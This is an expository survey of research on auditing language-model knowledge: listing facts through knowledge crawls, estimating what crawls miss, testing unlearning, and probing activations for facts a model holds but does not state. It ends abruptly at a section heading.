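# Whether a language model's knowledge can be fully listed, or a piece of it shown to be absent

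## What it means to list a model's knowledge or to show a fact absent

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or word fragment). Developers train it on a vast amount of writing, from which it learns many facts, along with skills such as translation and programming. Training produces no record of which facts the model has learned. This matters to auditors. A regulator may ask whether a model holds a private person's medical history, and a government may ask whether it holds hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would help someone cause serious harm, usually through biology, chemistry or cyber attacks. Some auditors want an inventory of everything the model knows, while others want proof that it lacks a particular piece of knowledge.

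### A store without an index

It is easy to list everything in a database or to show that a fact is absent from it. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, define a knowledge base as a finite set of statements, each made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw). Such a statement is called a triple, and it is the simplest unit for counting facts. A program can print every triple, and a search that returns nothing shows that a triple is missing from the base. On a closed-world reading, which suits a payroll system, any missing statement is false. On an open-world reading, which most web-scale knowledge bases follow, it is merely unknown, so a base with no entry for Australian citizenship leaves open whether Curie was Australian.

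*Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can list the knowledge stored in a language model or check directly whether it contains a given fact. Its examples come from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Given the words "Alan Turing was born in", GPT-3 assigned London a confidence of 83%. London is correct, but GPT-3 also assigns some probability to every other continuation. Turing never married, and Wikidata, a public knowledge base, records this with an explicit "no value" under spouse. GPT-3 had no such entry. Its top continuation for "Alan Turing married" was "Sara Lavington", at 21%, and for "Alan Turing and his wife" it was Sara Turing, his mother's name. Newer models would probably get Turing's marriage right, but they still assign probabilities to continuations, so the paper's argument applies to them too.

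The 2021 paper concedes that treating a model's output as a lookup is workable where confidence is very high. At lower confidence, someone has to choose a cut-off. For the computer scientist Yann LeCun, GPT-3 gave 67% to French citizenship, 26% to Canadian and a very low score to American. According to the paper, he is French and American, so any cut-off low enough to include his American citizenship would also include the false Canadian one.

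The difficulty comes from how a model stores what it has learned. Training sets the model's weights, or parameters, usually billions of numbers that together hold this knowledge. When the model receives a prompt, it combines the prompt with the weights to compute activations, which are intermediate numbers specific to that input, and uses these to compute the output probabilities. No single weight stands for a fact such as Turing's birthplace. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge as distributed and entangled across the parameters, with no unit that an engineer could identify as its location. Many facts share the same weights, and a network can hold more items than it has dimensions to keep them apart, an overlap known as superposition. Printing out all the weights would therefore not produce a list of the facts the model knows.

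### Four meanings of "absent"

Even the claim that a model knows something has no settled meaning. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, went through five definitions from philosophy, some of which require that whoever knows a fact also accepts what follows from it. They note that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and then, for "The city which is the capital of Germany is called", produce Hamburg. Does it know the capital? The word "absent" is no clearer, and people use it for at least four different findings:

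1. The model does not express the fact in its answers.
2. No available method reads the fact from the activations.
3. The fact does not return quickly under fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples and changes the weights somewhat.
4. The fact was never in the training data.

A harmless question about a bus shows how far these can come apart. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The full answer is Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012, and in 1,000 sampled answers "Volvo Buses" did not come up once, although plain "Volvo" did. Gekhman and colleagues then applied a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen property from the activations, here whether a proposed answer is correct.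 They had trained it on other questions. With two correct and four wrong candidates there are eight ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The model's own output probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of the eight pairs, the probe in all eight. Anyone who only questioned the model would have put the fact down as missing, or nearly so, while a reader of its activations would have found it. (The word "Volvo" stands in the question, so this one case does not settle how far the probe relied on that overlap.)

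The word "quickly" in the list matters because fine-tuning can teach a network facts it never held. A relearning test therefore measures whether a fact returns faster or more fully than new learning would explain.

Unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term for a strict standard based on training data. Exact unlearning requires that the procedure yield the same distribution of models as training from scratch without the data to be forgotten. The three authors argue that most published methods called unlearning instead lower the probability of certain outputs, scramble the activations, or train the model to refuse.

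However, their standard applies to documents, while an auditor usually cares about facts. A model retrained without F can still answer correctly if the same information appears elsewhere in D. For hazardous knowledge, often no one can specify F, because, as *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a fact or capability may derive from unknown records. To show that a fact was never in the training data, an auditor would therefore have to show that no document contained it in any wording.

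How thoroughly a fact must be removed depends on what access an adversary has. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, suggests that filtering harmful knowledge may require only suppressing the output, with actual removal reserved for purposes such as complying with data-protection law. Shankar and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that the only meaningful defence against hazardous knowledge is to make the model equivalent to one retrained without the data, but that suppression is enough to prevent verbatim copying of protected text. Specifying the adversary's access largely resolves this disagreement. If the adversary can only send prompts to a hosted model, suppression that withstands determined prompting may be adequate. Someone who has downloaded the weights can also read activations and fine-tune the model, so the original model's failure to state a fact offers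 little protection.

### Why presence is easier to show than absence

A fact is present in a language model if some prompt and some method of reading the result, such as looking at the answer or applying a probe, can recover it, possibly after a small change to the weights. It is absent if no combination of prompt, reading method and small weight change can recover it. One success therefore proves that the fact is present, but proving it absent requires ruling out every combination.

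A positive result shows that a model knows a fact only if it didn't come from guessing or from the test itself. A model that guesses gets a four-choice question right a quarter of the time. Fine-tuning on text that contains the fact may teach the model that fact, and a probe trained on the fact may have learned it independently of the model. Gekhman and colleagues therefore kept their test facts out of the probe's training. With such precautions, a positive result shows that the model knows the fact, even if other tests fail to find it.

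A negative result is not as conclusive, because nobody can test every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different twenty-token prompts. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) built an artificial dataset because they found it hard to find the right prompt for checking a real-world fact and expected many false negatives. Reading methods cannot be counted at all, since researchers keep inventing new ones. The changes to the weights, δ, need a limit because without one they could teach the model any fact, and no fact would count as absent from any model. A claim of absence is therefore definite only when it states which prompts, reading methods and weight changes it covers.

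Tests for dangerous capabilities have the same problem. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound on what the model can do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes that there is always another way to improve a model's score, so there is no clear point at which testers have tried hard enough. Its working answer is for testers to match the effort a motivated bad actor would make. A claim that a capability is absent then covers only what such an actor could get the model to do, which changes as attackers get better tools.

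WMDP is the benchmark most often used to test for hazardous knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled several thousand four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, they asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous information. They write that a model with a low score "likely" lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, and they are right to hedge. A score near 25%, the chance level, shows only that the model did not pick out the right answers in this format. It might still give them in another format or after fine-tuning, and it might know the more sensitive facts that the questions stand in for.

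A failed search is still evidence that a fact is absent, and its strength depends on how often the same search succeeds when the fact is present. Suppose an auditor starts at even odds that a fact is present and uses a method that never reports a fact falsely. If the method finds 99% of the facts known to be in a model, a failure lowers the probability that the target is present to about 1%. If it finds only half of them, the probability falls to one in three. These results depend on which known facts the auditor uses to test the method, because a method that finds ordinary facts reliably may do much worse on one that somebody has tried to remove.

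### Listing everything and testing one fact

A complete list of a model's knowledge would show whether the model knows any given fact, so making the list is at least as hard as testing for a single fact. In practice it is much harder, because a tester already knows which fact to look for. The tester can phrase the question in many ways, train a probe for the fact and fine-tune the model on related material. Someone compiling a list must also come up with the facts to test.

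Testing every possible answer is impractical even for one relation. Gekhman and colleagues note that covering every possible answer to who a given person is married to would mean considering about 8.2 billion people. Even if that were practical, a test with a false-positive rate of one in a million would produce about 8,200 false spouses for that one person. Auditors avoid this problem by having the model supply the candidates. In knowledge crawling, for instance, they ask it about one entity, then about every entity named in its answers, and so on. This again gives a lower bound, which is how *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) describes the number of persons found in one such crawl. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), Wang, Niu and colleagues consider it infeasible to identify even all the knowledge related to the entities they search from.

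It is also unclear what a finished list would contain. The 2023 survey of knowledge bases gives the example of Albert Einstein's hobbies, which included playing the violin but may or may not have included going for walks and eating chocolate. Completeness makes sense only for well-defined relations, such as place of birth. A language model has no fixed set of relations. For example, GPT-3 correctly named several of Turing's colleagues, although the major knowledge bases have no "worked with" relation.

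A tester can check a model only for facts they can name. A biosecurity expert can test for each item on her list of worries, but her tests won't cover a dangerous fact that no expert thought to write down.

### Facts that a model can work out

A model can also reach a fact that its weights do not hold directly by combining others that they do. Wu and colleagues give an example about an invented family. The fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross is removed from a model, but the model retains the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. Under the rules of their dataset, the removed fact follows from these two.

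Wu and colleagues count a fact as deeply unlearned only if it is neither among the facts left in the model nor deducible from them by a given set of rules. They tested four unlearning methods on four models, using 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, with 48 rules. The methods removed the target fact itself well enough. But when the goal was to stop a single fact from being deduced, they either left too many of the supporting facts in the model or removed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

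In that dataset the rules and facts were all known in advance. Wang and colleagues instead studied what models have retained from the Harry Potter novels. A model may no longer state that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but still retain the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly. They count a chain of supporting facts as broken when the model's confidence in its weakest link falls below a threshold, and they look for the set of links that is easiest to cut. They find the chains using the model's answers together with entities decoded from its activations, which revealed chains that the answers alone had missed. Any chain that neither source reveals stays intact, so the method can show a fact absent only relative to the chains that someone has found.

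This also makes a fact's absence from the training data weaker evidence that the model cannot produce it. If no training document said that Wyatt was Camila's child, but one document named her husband and another named the same man as Wyatt's father, the model could still name Wyatt as her child.

Skills are even harder to list than facts. Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something, and only the first kind of knowledge can be broken into triples. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained without permission on worked mathematical solutions. Even if its developer made it refuse every problem in that collection, it might still reason better about other problems because it had trained on those solutions. Hazardous knowledge is partly skill too. Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high WMDP score may lack the reasoning to combine what it knows.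 Conversely, a model that reasons well may reconstruct some missing hazardous knowledge from ordinary science. Deciding how much of that science must be removed before the dangerous part counts as absent is a policy choice, as Yoon and colleagues say of chemistry.

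## Listing facts by questioning the model

The largest lists of a language model's knowledge come from knowledge crawling. A crawl begins with one seed entity, such as the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The auditor asks the model for every fact it can give about him, in the form of triples such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT). The objects in these triples may be dates, numbers, phrases or named entities, and the auditor queues the named entities that haven't come up before. The auditor then asks about each entity in the queue, such as MIT, and adds any new entities from the answers. One crawl that started from Bush reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three. The crawl ends when the queue is empty or the auditor stops paying for it, and a program then merges the duplicates.

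Because the model's own answers supply the next questions, a crawl may turn up facts that no tester thought to ask about.

### From seventy facts to a hundred million

Cohen, Geva and colleagues introduced the method in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023), using a version of GPT-3. At each step, they used separate prompts to get the relations that apply to an entity, such as place of birth, and the objects of each relation. They also had the model reword the names of entities and relations, reran the prompts with each wording, and accepted an object only if at least two wordings of a relation produced it.

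Cohen and colleagues guarded against invented facts mainly by letting the model answer "Don't know". To show GPT-3 when to do this, they collected questions it got wrong and put them into the prompt with "Don't know" as the answer. For example, if GPT-3 names the basketball player Klay Thompson as Bill Clinton's child, that question goes into the prompt. On 100 test entities, the crawl without these precautions had an accuracy of 54.6% for facts one step from the seed and 43.4% for facts within two steps. With them, accuracy was 83.3% and 82.0%, and about 91% on a further 20 very famous entities. A two-step crawl produced roughly 70 facts per seed on the entities used for development. They stopped at two steps partly because of the cost and partly because one wrong answer leads to questions about the wrong things.

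Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, went much further with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. They used a single prompt to request all the triples about an entity, since separate prompts for each relation would have cost too much. Early attempts strayed into translations and linguistic trivia. Standard software for recognising names did not help, because it is designed for whole sentences, so they used the model itself to decide which objects were named entities. The crawl ran for 27 hours and cost $3,500, including trial runs. When they stopped it ten steps from the seed, it had collected 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities, which they named GPTKB.

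Merging the duplicates in GPTKB was harder than collecting the triples. A program grouped similar relation names, such as "isA" and "instanceOf", which cut the number of relations from 788,000 to 567,000. It also compared entries for people with the same birth date, and merged two of them if their names were close in meaning and 30% of their triples were identical. It did not do this for other kinds of entity, so GPTKB has separate entries for "The Elbe River", "River Elbe" and "Elbe", which do not all give the same length for the river.

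A year later the group repeated the crawl with GPT-4.1, then among the strongest models available. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *GPTKB v1.5* that the new crawl took 18 days and cost $14,136 to reach the same depth, and yielded 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. The two totals are nearly equal, but they are a poor measure of which model has more knowledge, because the group chose when to stop each crawl.

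### Does a crawl ever finish?

Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, asked whether a crawl would run out of entities if nobody stopped it. They chose three subjects small enough to exhaust: the ancient city of Babylon, the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of German shares. They prompted the model to return an empty list for anything off the subject. They crawled each subject ten times with GPT-4.1-mini, changing nothing between runs and keeping the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, at zero. All 30 of these base runs ended on their own, typically within two to three hours.

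They then varied the Babylon crawl, using ten different seeds, a higher temperature, ten prompt languages and five other models.

| Crawl | Runs that ended | Average number of entities |
|---|---|---|
| Babylon, GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 1,670 |
| *The Big Bang Theory*, GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 163 |
| DAX 40, GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 274 |
| Babylon, ten different seeds | 10 of 10 | 1,683 |
| Babylon, higher temperature | 10 of 10 | 1,706 |
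| Babylon, ten languages | 7 of 10 | 3,896 |
| Babylon, gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 960 |
| Babylon, Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 737 |
| Babylon, Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | 440,000 |
| Babylon, DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | 190,000 |
| Babylon, Teuken 7B | 0 of 2 | 5,199 |

The researchers stopped the Italian, German and French crawls, which were still running after 96 hours. These crawls had begun producing longer and longer synonyms. The Italian one, for example, went from "governo di Elam" (the government of Elam, a neighbouring kingdom) to "governo di Elam durante il periodo babilonese" (the same government "during the Babylonian period") and treated the second phrase as a new entity. The English, Spanish and Russian crawls ended normally. The researchers found no significant link between the number of entities in a language and its share of the web.

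The three models that failed to finish in English went wrong in other ways. Llama 4 Scout produced Wikidata-style identifiers such as Q768509, many of them invented, and strayed to Iraq's Central Bank, which dates from 1947. DeepSeek-R1 classed "section of Babylon" as a named entity. Teuken, a small European model, kept repeating one syllable to make up longer and longer names, such as "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu", and the crawler treated each one as a new entity to ask about. Teuken also kept breaking the required output format.

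No one yet knows whether a crawl of everything would finish, since one subject that sets off this behaviour could keep it running for ever. Giordano and Razniewski suggest a rule for interpreting crawls that were stopped early. Babylon needed about 20 steps, so in a crawl stopped at step *n*, every subject reached by step *n* − 20 should be complete. Both GPTKB crawls stopped at step 10, so by that rule no subject in either is certain to be complete. Narrow subjects close to the seed may still be complete, since the DAX 40 needed only eight steps.

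### Two crawls of the same model

The 30 base runs also show how much a model's list changes when someone asks for it again. To compare two lists, Giordano and Razniewski divided the number of entities that appear in both by the number that appear in either. Identical lists would score 1. The average score was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for *The Big Bang Theory* and 0.51 for the DAX 40. Part of the difference is only wording. When the researchers also counted near-synonyms as matches, 58% to 69% of the entities in one run had a counterpart in another.

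The overlap was lowest for obscure entities. In the Babylon runs it was 0.22 for entities with no Wikidata entry and 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the longest entries. The runs agreed on whole triples even less often than on names. The ten runs produced 53,320 distinct triples about Babylon. About 61% of these appeared in only one run, and 1,160 appeared in all ten. Two of the runs gave the same seven facts about the Celestial Bull, a figure from Babylonian myth, while the other eight gave none.

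Why does an entity go missing? Giordano and Razniewski took 20 entities that were in their first run but not in their second, and traced each one:

- Ten were missing because the entities that had led to them in the first run never came up in the second. Nobody asked about King Tushratta in the second run because none of the three entities that had named him appeared there.
- Three were missing because the entity that led to them lacked the necessary fact, or appeared under another name.
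- Five were there after all in a different spelling, such as "Marduk" for "God Marduk".
- Two were there too, but the model had classed them as plain text instead of named entities.

So in most of these cases the crawl had never put the question. The model may well have known about Tushratta in both runs.

Repeating a question also brings out more facts. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In the largest group of similar answers, 52 runs gave about 21 triples each and 79 different triples in total, some of them paraphrases. Changing the language has a larger effect. Entity lists from Babylon crawls in different languages overlapped by only 0.06 after machine translation into English, partly because of translation noise.

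Giordano and Razniewski conclude that crawling gives a stable view of the core of a model's factual knowledge, especially when an auditor combines several runs. Their released lists keep only the triples found in at least three of the ten runs. The conclusion is fair for well-known facts, because changing the seed or the temperature barely changed the size of the list or its degree of overlap. But requiring agreement between runs shortens the list. Three runs had between 564 and 689 entities in common, while a single run had about 1,670. An auditor looking for a private person's medical history or an unusual piece of hazardous knowledge needs the obscure facts that this filter tends to remove.

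A crawl terminates when the model's answers stop producing new names, but this does not prove that the list is complete. All ten Babylon crawls terminated, yet each listed hundreds of entities that another had missed, so they cannot all have been complete. A crawl would also terminate, almost immediately, if the model returned an empty list for every subject.

### Estimating what both crawls missed

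Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what fraction of the lake's fish were in the first. This method, called capture-recapture, can also give a rough idea of how much two crawls missed. The arithmetic that follows is an illustration based on averages from Giordano and Razniewski, who do not make this estimate themselves.

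Take two Babylon lists of 1,670 entities with an overlap of 0.33. If *m* is the number of shared entities, the lists together contain 3,340 − *m* different ones, so

*m* / (3,340 − *m*) = 0.33, which gives *m* ≈ 830.

About half of the second list was therefore already in the first. If the first list also holds about half of everything a crawl could produce, the total is

1,670 × 1,670 / 830 ≈ 3,400.

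The two lists contain about 2,500 different entities, which leaves some 850 that neither of them found.

Spelling variants push this estimate up, because an entity spelled two ways is counted as two entities that the lists do not share. If a quarter of the apparently unshared names are variants, as five of the 20 traced entities were, the number shared rises to about 1,040 and the estimated total falls to about 2,700.

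The other errors lower the estimate. The formula assumes that the two lists are independent, but both runs used the same model and prompt and started from the same seed, so the second run was likely to miss whatever the first had missed. Two identical runs would produce the same list, and the estimate would equal the length of that list, however much the model had left out.

The formula also assumes that every entity is equally likely to be listed, but obscure ones are less likely to be. A model could list the same 740 famous entities every time and have a 9.3% chance of listing each of 10,000 obscure ones. Two crawls of it would again give lists of about 1,670 entities, with about 830 in common. The estimate would still be 3,400, but the true total would be about 10,700, and nothing in the two lists would reveal the error. The estimate also doesn't separate real entities from invented ones,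 and Giordano and Razniewski did not check their lists for accuracy.

Repeating a question more times allows a better estimate of how many items the model has yet to list. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, repeatedly asked models to name mathematical theorems or human diseases. They discarded names they could not find in an outside database, then counted how many items had come up once, twice, three times and so on. Their method, KnowSum, builds on the idea from ecology that if many items have come up only once, many others have probably not come up yet. It uses the first few counts to estimate how many new items would appear if someone asked 100 times as many questions.

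Llama 3 70B named 1,777 diseases, and KnowSum estimated its total at 7,564. According to the paper, models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, but seven of the nine models had already named more than half of their estimated total of theorems. Qwen2.5 7B named 763 diseases and its estimated total was also 763, which would mean it had no more diseases to list. But the database lists 11,872 diseases, and the model could probably give some information about at least some of the others if asked about them by name. KnowSum estimates how much more the same questioning would elicit, so it can't count facts that this questioning would almost never elicit. A model can hold an answer that does not appear in a thousand samples.

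### Invented facts and missing facts

A crawl can list facts that the model made up or leave out facts that it knows, and precautions against one error tend to increase the other. When Cohen and colleagues allowed GPT-3 to answer "Don't know", the number of facts found by a two-step crawl fell from about 88 per seed to 46, and rewording the questions reversed only part of the drop.

For the GPT-4.1 crawl, Hu and colleagues had a second language model check 1,000 random triples against web search results. It rated 75.5% true, 5.0% plausible and 19.5% false. A manual check of 100 triples found 75% correct and 14% wrong. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* contrasts these results with GPT-4.1's 90.2% score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gap is partly due to format, since picking one of four answers is easier than stating a fact unprompted,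 but it still suggests that such tests overstate how well a model recalls facts.

The same audit examined 50 triples that it could not confirm. In 32 of them, the subject was real but the object was wrong. One gives William McKinley, who died in 1901, as the current representative of a congressional district in Ohio. Nine had subjects that were ambiguous, very obscure or non-existent. The other nine had odd relations, probably because the merging program had grouped relations that mean different things. For example, it had merged "founder" with "founder of", which swaps the founder with the thing founded. So some errors in the list come from the auditor's software rather than the model.

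The most interesting facts on such a list, those about obscure subjects, are also the hardest to check. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write encyclopedia articles from memory, following the links from each article to the next. The largest crawl, with GPT-5-mini, reached about a million articles. In a random sample of its claims, web sources supported 68.4% and contradicted 1.2%, and there was not enough evidence to judge the remaining 30.5%. The share of supported claims fell from 94% one step from the starting topic to 56% six steps away, while the share of contradicted claims stayed at 2% or below. Saeed and Razniewski call the model's main failure "silence, not error", but concede that an unsupported claim may be either rare knowledge or a plausible invention. They cannot tell which from their evidence, so the rate of invention on obscure subjects remains unknown.

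Asking a model the same questions again and keeping only the answers that repeat seems to remove many guesses, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining answers are true. The evidence comes from *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which aims to detect companies that sell access to one model and secretly serve another. It uses questions obscure enough that other models often answer differently, but not so obscure that the model's own answers keep changing. When asked such questions again, four models repeated their earlier answers 84–93% of the time, partly because Fang and colleagues had selected questions with stable answers. On still more obscure questions, the models repeated their answers only 39–45% of the time. Some of the stable answers were wrong, and a filter based on repetition would keep them.

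Missing facts are harder to study than invented ones, because there is no complete list to compare with. Cohen and colleagues reported only the number of correct facts, since they had no way to know how many there should have been. Marriages allow one check within the list itself, because if A is married to B then B is married to A. In the GPT-4.1 crawl, only 16% of spouse triples also appeared in reverse. For the audit, the model was asked again about 100 of the missing reversals. It gave the expected name in 9% of cases, an empty answer in 13% and a wrong name in the rest. Some of the original statements were presumably false, so their reversals would have been false too. In other cases, the model could probably name the spouse when asked about one partner but not the other, and an auditor who asked only about the second partner would have recorded the fact as absent.

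The wording of the prompt also causes the model to omit facts. The GPTKB prompt suggests 50 to 100 triples or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. In the GPT-4o-mini crawl, the model returned 10 triples for 860,000 entities, 50 for 66,000, and close to one of those numbers for most of the others. It is unlikely that the model contains exactly ten facts about each of 860,000 entities, so it probably gave about as many as the prompt suggested.

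### Subjects on which the model refuses to answer

Developers train many models to decline requests about hazardous subjects and private individuals. None of these crawls was meant to test what happens on these subjects, but their design and results give some indication.

A crawl, which asks a model many narrow and innocuous questions, may reveal much of its knowledge even when a general question about that knowledge does not. When asked how many individual people it knows, ChatGPT replied that it doesn't "know" any, but the crawl of GPT-4.1 listed 1.2 million. Each correct fact a crawl produces counts as evidence that the model knows it.

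An empty answer is much harder to interpret. The GPTKB prompt tells the model to return an empty list if it does not know the subject or if the subject is not a named entity. The model might also return one when it declines to discuss a subject. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about 5.8 million names and got empty lists for half of them, with no record of why. If the model returns nothing for one entity, the crawl also misses any entities that only that answer would have named, as happened with Tushratta.

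*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* searched the GPT-4.1 list for sensitive information about people. It found no postal addresses, two phone numbers and one email address, and it describes the model's knowledge as well filtered. There are at least three possible reasons for so few results: GPT-4.1 may never have learned such details, it may have learned them and been trained to withhold them, or a request for facts about a person may bring out the sort of thing an encyclopedia would print. The paper states that it offers no formal privacy guarantee and does not study what a determined attacker could extract.

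Crawls may also miss hazardous scientific knowledge because they list very little science. In a random sample of 1,000 entities from the GPT-4.1 list, 60% belonged to the humanities, 23.8% to the arts, 0.2% to science and none to health. GPT-4.1 clearly knows more biology than this sample reflects. The crawl probably missed it because crawls follow named entities such as people, films and villages, whereas much scientific knowledge concerns quantities, mechanisms and procedures, which never enter the queue. A crawl could therefore miss hazardous knowledge even if the model never refused to answer.

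To tell whether a model is refusing to state a fact or doesn't know it, researchers could crawl a version from before its refusal training and compare the two lists. They would need to crawl each version more than once, because two runs on the same model differ in about half of their entities.

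## Facts a model holds but does not say

When a model gives a wrong answer or no answer, questioning alone can't show whether it lacks the fact or holds it but doesn't say it. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by reading the model's activations, usually with a probe.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, for every token. A probe turns one of these vectors into a score. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by its own weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples without changing the model's weights.

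Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe, which picked out the maker of the Volvo B58 bus, to judge whether an answer is correct. They paired 2,000 questions with candidate answers, gave the model each pair, and recorded its activations. They then trained a separate probe on each layer and kept the one that did best on a further set of questions. With half as many training questions, the probe performed nearly as well.

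What a probe learns depends heavily on its training examples. If researchers collect a model's right answers to some questions and its wrong answers to others, the right answers will mostly come from subjects the model knows. The probe may then learn to detect whether the model knows a subject, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. If the researchers write the wrong answers themselves, the model will assign most of them a low probability, and the probe may learn to detect improbable text. Gekhman and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by pairing a right and a wrong answer that the model itself gave to the same question. They used questions the model normally got right, then raised the randomness of its output until it also produced a wrong answer.

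### Measuring hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge relative to a method of scoring answers. For a given question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one. The model's knowledge, *K*, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score:

*K* = (pairs with the correct answer ahead) / (all pairs)

If *K* is 1, the model fully knows the fact by that scoring method. The complete definition also averages over every wording of the question.

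The Volvo question is an example of how the count works. The researchers measured how probable each answer was. They also showed Gemma 2 9B each candidate, asked whether it was correct, and used the probability of a "yes" as the score. The table compares these scores with the probe's.

| Candidate | Correct? | Score when asked to verify | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | 0.980 | 0.465 |
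| Volvo | Yes | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | No | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | No | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |

When the model verifies answers, it scores "Volvo Buses" above three of the four wrong candidates and level with "BMW Group", and it scores "Volvo" above two. The right answer scores higher in five of the eight pairs, so *K* is 0.625, compared with 1 for the probe. But *K* measures only whether right answers score higher than wrong ones. The probe's top score is below 0.5, so someone who used it to accept or reject single answers would have rejected all six.

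A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some method that reads the activations gives a higher average *K* than every method that uses only the output probabilities. The margin must be large enough to rule out chance. Nobody can try every output-based method, so Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with three: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the verification score.

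The study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Questions about these relations have one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, the study sampled 1,000 answers from the model, used another language model to grade them, and added the true answer if it had not come up. The probe scored higher than all three output-based methods for every model and every relation. On average, it scored 40% higher than the best output-based method, so an output-based *K* of 0.50 would correspond to a probe *K* of 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, which was much better at verifying answers than at producing them.

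All 1,000 sampled answers were wrong on 56% of the questions. On 9% of all questions, the model never produced the true answer, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong candidate. Under stricter conditions that also required the model to give the true answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2% of all questions, or about one in eight of those on which every sample was wrong.

The probe is unlikely to have put the true spouse first by luck, because the graders handled about 315,000 answers to the spouse questions, or more than 200 per question for each model. But the true answers came from Wikidata and the wrong ones came from the model, so the probe might partly favour names of real people over names that the model had garbled or invented. Adding real but wrong names from Wikidata to the candidates could test this.

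### Whether a better prompt would do

Gekhman and colleagues used a single wording per question to save computation, so the model may be able to state some of this knowledge when asked differently. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, suggest that a model may be able to state seemingly hidden knowledge in the right context.

In one study, researchers wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and put them to 13 models. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. It counted as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model had to name both the club where the band Oasis played its first gig and the band that played its first gig at that club.

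The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. When they could write out intermediate reasoning before answering, they still could not recall 11–12%. The models had the most trouble recalling obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages and 99.5% from the most-read, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-read pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-read.

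These results come from prominent, public facts, so they do not mean that frontier models hold 95% of everything ever written. Some passages may also have helped a model guess, although the researchers tried to remove guessable facts. The results still weaken any claim that a model lacks a fact if that claim rests on a few direct questions, even when nobody can inspect the activations.

A model that gets a question wrong can sometimes complete the correct answer when given only the first token. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this on 16 open-weight models in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens.

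The hint itself provides information, since anyone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and, separately, with the first token of its partner's. They matched the tokens so that the model had assigned them about equal probability. If the hint only supplied information, the model should have been equally confident continuing from either token. Four models were more confident after the correct token in 60–67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so they recognised many correct first tokens, though far from all.

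### Reading an answer that the model conceals

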